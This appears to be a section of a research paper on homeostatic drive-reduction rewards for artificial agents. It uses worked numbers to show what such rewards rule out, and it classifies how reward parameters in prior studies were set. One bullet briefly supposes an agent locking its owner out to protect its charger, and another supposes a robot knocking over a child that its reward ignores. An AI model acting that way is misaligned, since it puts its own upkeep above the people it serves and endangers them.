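The argument from viability in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* gives a good reason to treat agents' bodies as important. In the paper, an agent is vulnerable if its poor condition makes it less able to look after itself. In one simulation, an agent can no longer move once its energy falls below −0.7.

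The drive function in that simulation, however, is the squared deviation from zero, which does not change abruptly at −0.7. It rises from 0.48 to 0.50 as energy falls from −0.69 to −0.71. An agent that plans ahead can still learn to stay above the limit, because once it is immobile it cannot fetch food, and its later drives will be higher. The body's limits therefore affect behaviour through their later consequences, but they do not determine the exponent, the reward scale of 100 or the coupling weight of 0.5. The paper does not derive any of these values.

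### What a drive function rules out

A better defence of homeostatic reward is that it excludes some bad rewards altogether, whatever its parameters.

One of these is a reward that grows without limit. Since drive is never negative, the formula for total reward implies that an agent can never collect more than D_0, its drive at the start. An agent that begins with a drive of 16 can collect at most 16, whatever it does and however long it lives. By contrast, an agent that gets 1 point for each meal and eats at every step has a discounted total of 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Without discounting, its total increases forever.

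The drive-reduction form also stops an agent from making itself hungry for the pleasure of eating. With n/m = 2 and γ = 0.9, an agent that lets its deficit grow from 2 to 4 receives a reward of −12. Eating back down to 2 at the next step earns 12, worth 10.8 after discounting, so the agent is worse off by 1.2. An agent whose only reward was deprivation multiplied by portion size, as in earlier models, would earn more by staying hungry. Suppose it loses 1 unit per step and eats 2 units every second step. It earns 4 per meal if its deficit is 2 before each meal, but 8 if its deficit is 4.

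These are real restrictions, and a designer gets them without tuning anything. They have limits, though:

- They apply only if all reward comes from the drive. The constant bonus for tasty food in the overeating simulations is enough to break the upper bound, because the agent collects it at every meal.
- They concern the body and not the world around it. An agent that never overfills its battery may still lock its owner out to protect the charger.
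- They also exclude some rewards that work well. Booth and colleagues report the best reward from an earlier study of a version of the hunger-and-thirst world that runs on without a time limit. It gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. No drive function with thirst as a need can reproduce this, since thirst would have to improve the agent's condition.

### A test for reward engineering

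Whether a choice counts as reward engineering depends on the designer's purpose. Purposes are hard to verify, but one can ask how each parameter got its value. The answer will usually be one of these:

- Measured: evidence that would exist without the trained agent fixes the value, such as a death rate or an animal's appetite in a separate experiment.
- Tuned: someone changed the value after watching how the agent behaved.
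- Default: someone copied the value from earlier work or picked it for convenience.

A biologist who fits a model to a rat also uses observed behaviour, but to explain the rat rather than improve it. The test of such a model is whether its fitted values predict anything that the researchers did not use for fitting. A designer may also learn from an agent's mistakes. Knox and colleagues allow for this when they advise using observed behaviour only to improve how the reward measures outcomes, or to adjust a separate shaping reward. If a designer learns from a stranded robot that a rescue costs more than anyone had thought, raising the weight on charge corrects a measurement, and the designer could defend the new weight to someone who had never seen the robot.

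| Case | How the values were set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keramati and Gutkin, n > m > 1 | chosen to reproduce four known behaviours | fitted to animals; later predictions barely test the exponents |
| Duriez and colleagues, salt-hungry rats | setpoint fitted to the rats' choices, exponents not inferred | setpoint fitted, exponents default |
| Jiang and colleagues, fruit flies | starvation risk set from lifespan, shape of the curve assumed | level measured, shape default |
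| Laurencon and colleagues, n = m = 2 | equal weights for simplicity | default |
| Dulberg and colleagues, n = 4, m = 2 | no reason given for the exponents; discount factor picked after comparing results | exponents default, discount factor tuned |
| *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* | squared drive and w = 0.5 stated without derivation | default |
| Bryson's rule in control engineering | largest acceptable deviations, then trial and error | starts from stated limits, ends tuned |
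| Smith and colleagues, soft maximin | several shapes compared by the agents' scores | openly engineered |

Researchers most often leave the exponents in artificial agents at default values. This does not quite fit the definition of reward engineering, since they were not aiming at any particular priority between needs. But a default exponent sets an agent's priorities just as much as a tuned one does. For an agent that people intend to use, an unexamined default seems worse than honest tuning, because an engineer who tunes a weight has at least looked at what it does.

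The control engineers' procedure is fairly good because they start with limits that other people can question and admit that they adjust the weights afterwards. The designer of a homeostatic agent could do the same.

### Does the form save the designer any work?

Writing a drive function takes much less work than writing down a value for every internal state. Five needs with 11 possible levels each make 161,051 states, while the formula requires 5 setpoints, 4 relative weights and 2 exponents. Most of this saving comes from using a formula at all, and the hand-written rewards for driving are also sums of a few weighted terms. The homeostatic form is distinctive because each term has a natural stopping point and the value of a resource changes with the agent's condition.

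The designer of a drive function still has to decide what counts as a need. Knox and colleagues include a check for missing attributes, because an agent has no incentive to consider anything its reward leaves out. For example, a robot whose drive covers only charge and temperature has no reason to avoid knocking over a child. Keramati and Gutkin similarly acknowledge that their theory of animals applies only to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system.

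Most robots also have a job, which usually isn't a bodily need. Suppose a delivery robot gets 1 point for each delivery in addition to its drive-reduction reward. Its drive is the square of its battery deficit, measured in tenths of a full charge, so at half charge the drive is 25. The split of the reward gives a penalty of 25(1 − γ) for each step at half charge. At γ = 0.99 the penalty is 0.25, so one delivery offsets four such steps. At γ = 0.9 it is 2.5, so one delivery offsets less than half a step. People often adjust the discount factor to help an agent learn, but lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 in this robot would also make battery charge ten times as important relative to deliveries.

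The designer could prevent this by writing the penalty as D itself and adding the shaping part separately. That would also solve another problem, which is that the usual drive-reduction reward employs the same function D both as a guide for learning and as the objective. Someone who raises n because the agent then learns faster has also changed which needs come first. A second function E can take over the guiding:

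(E_t − γE_(t+1)) − (1 − γ)D_(t+1)

In the earlier example with n/m = 2, let E be the plain deficit. The totals become 2.74 for eating gradually and 2.40 for waiting, instead of 14.74 and 14.40. The difference is still 0.34, so the better path is the same. The designer can tune E by trial and error to suit the learning algorithm without changing the best policy, provided that E, like D, is zero at the setpoint. The exponents and weights in D then only specify how bad each internal state is, so any change to them needs a reason unrelated to how quickly the agent learns.
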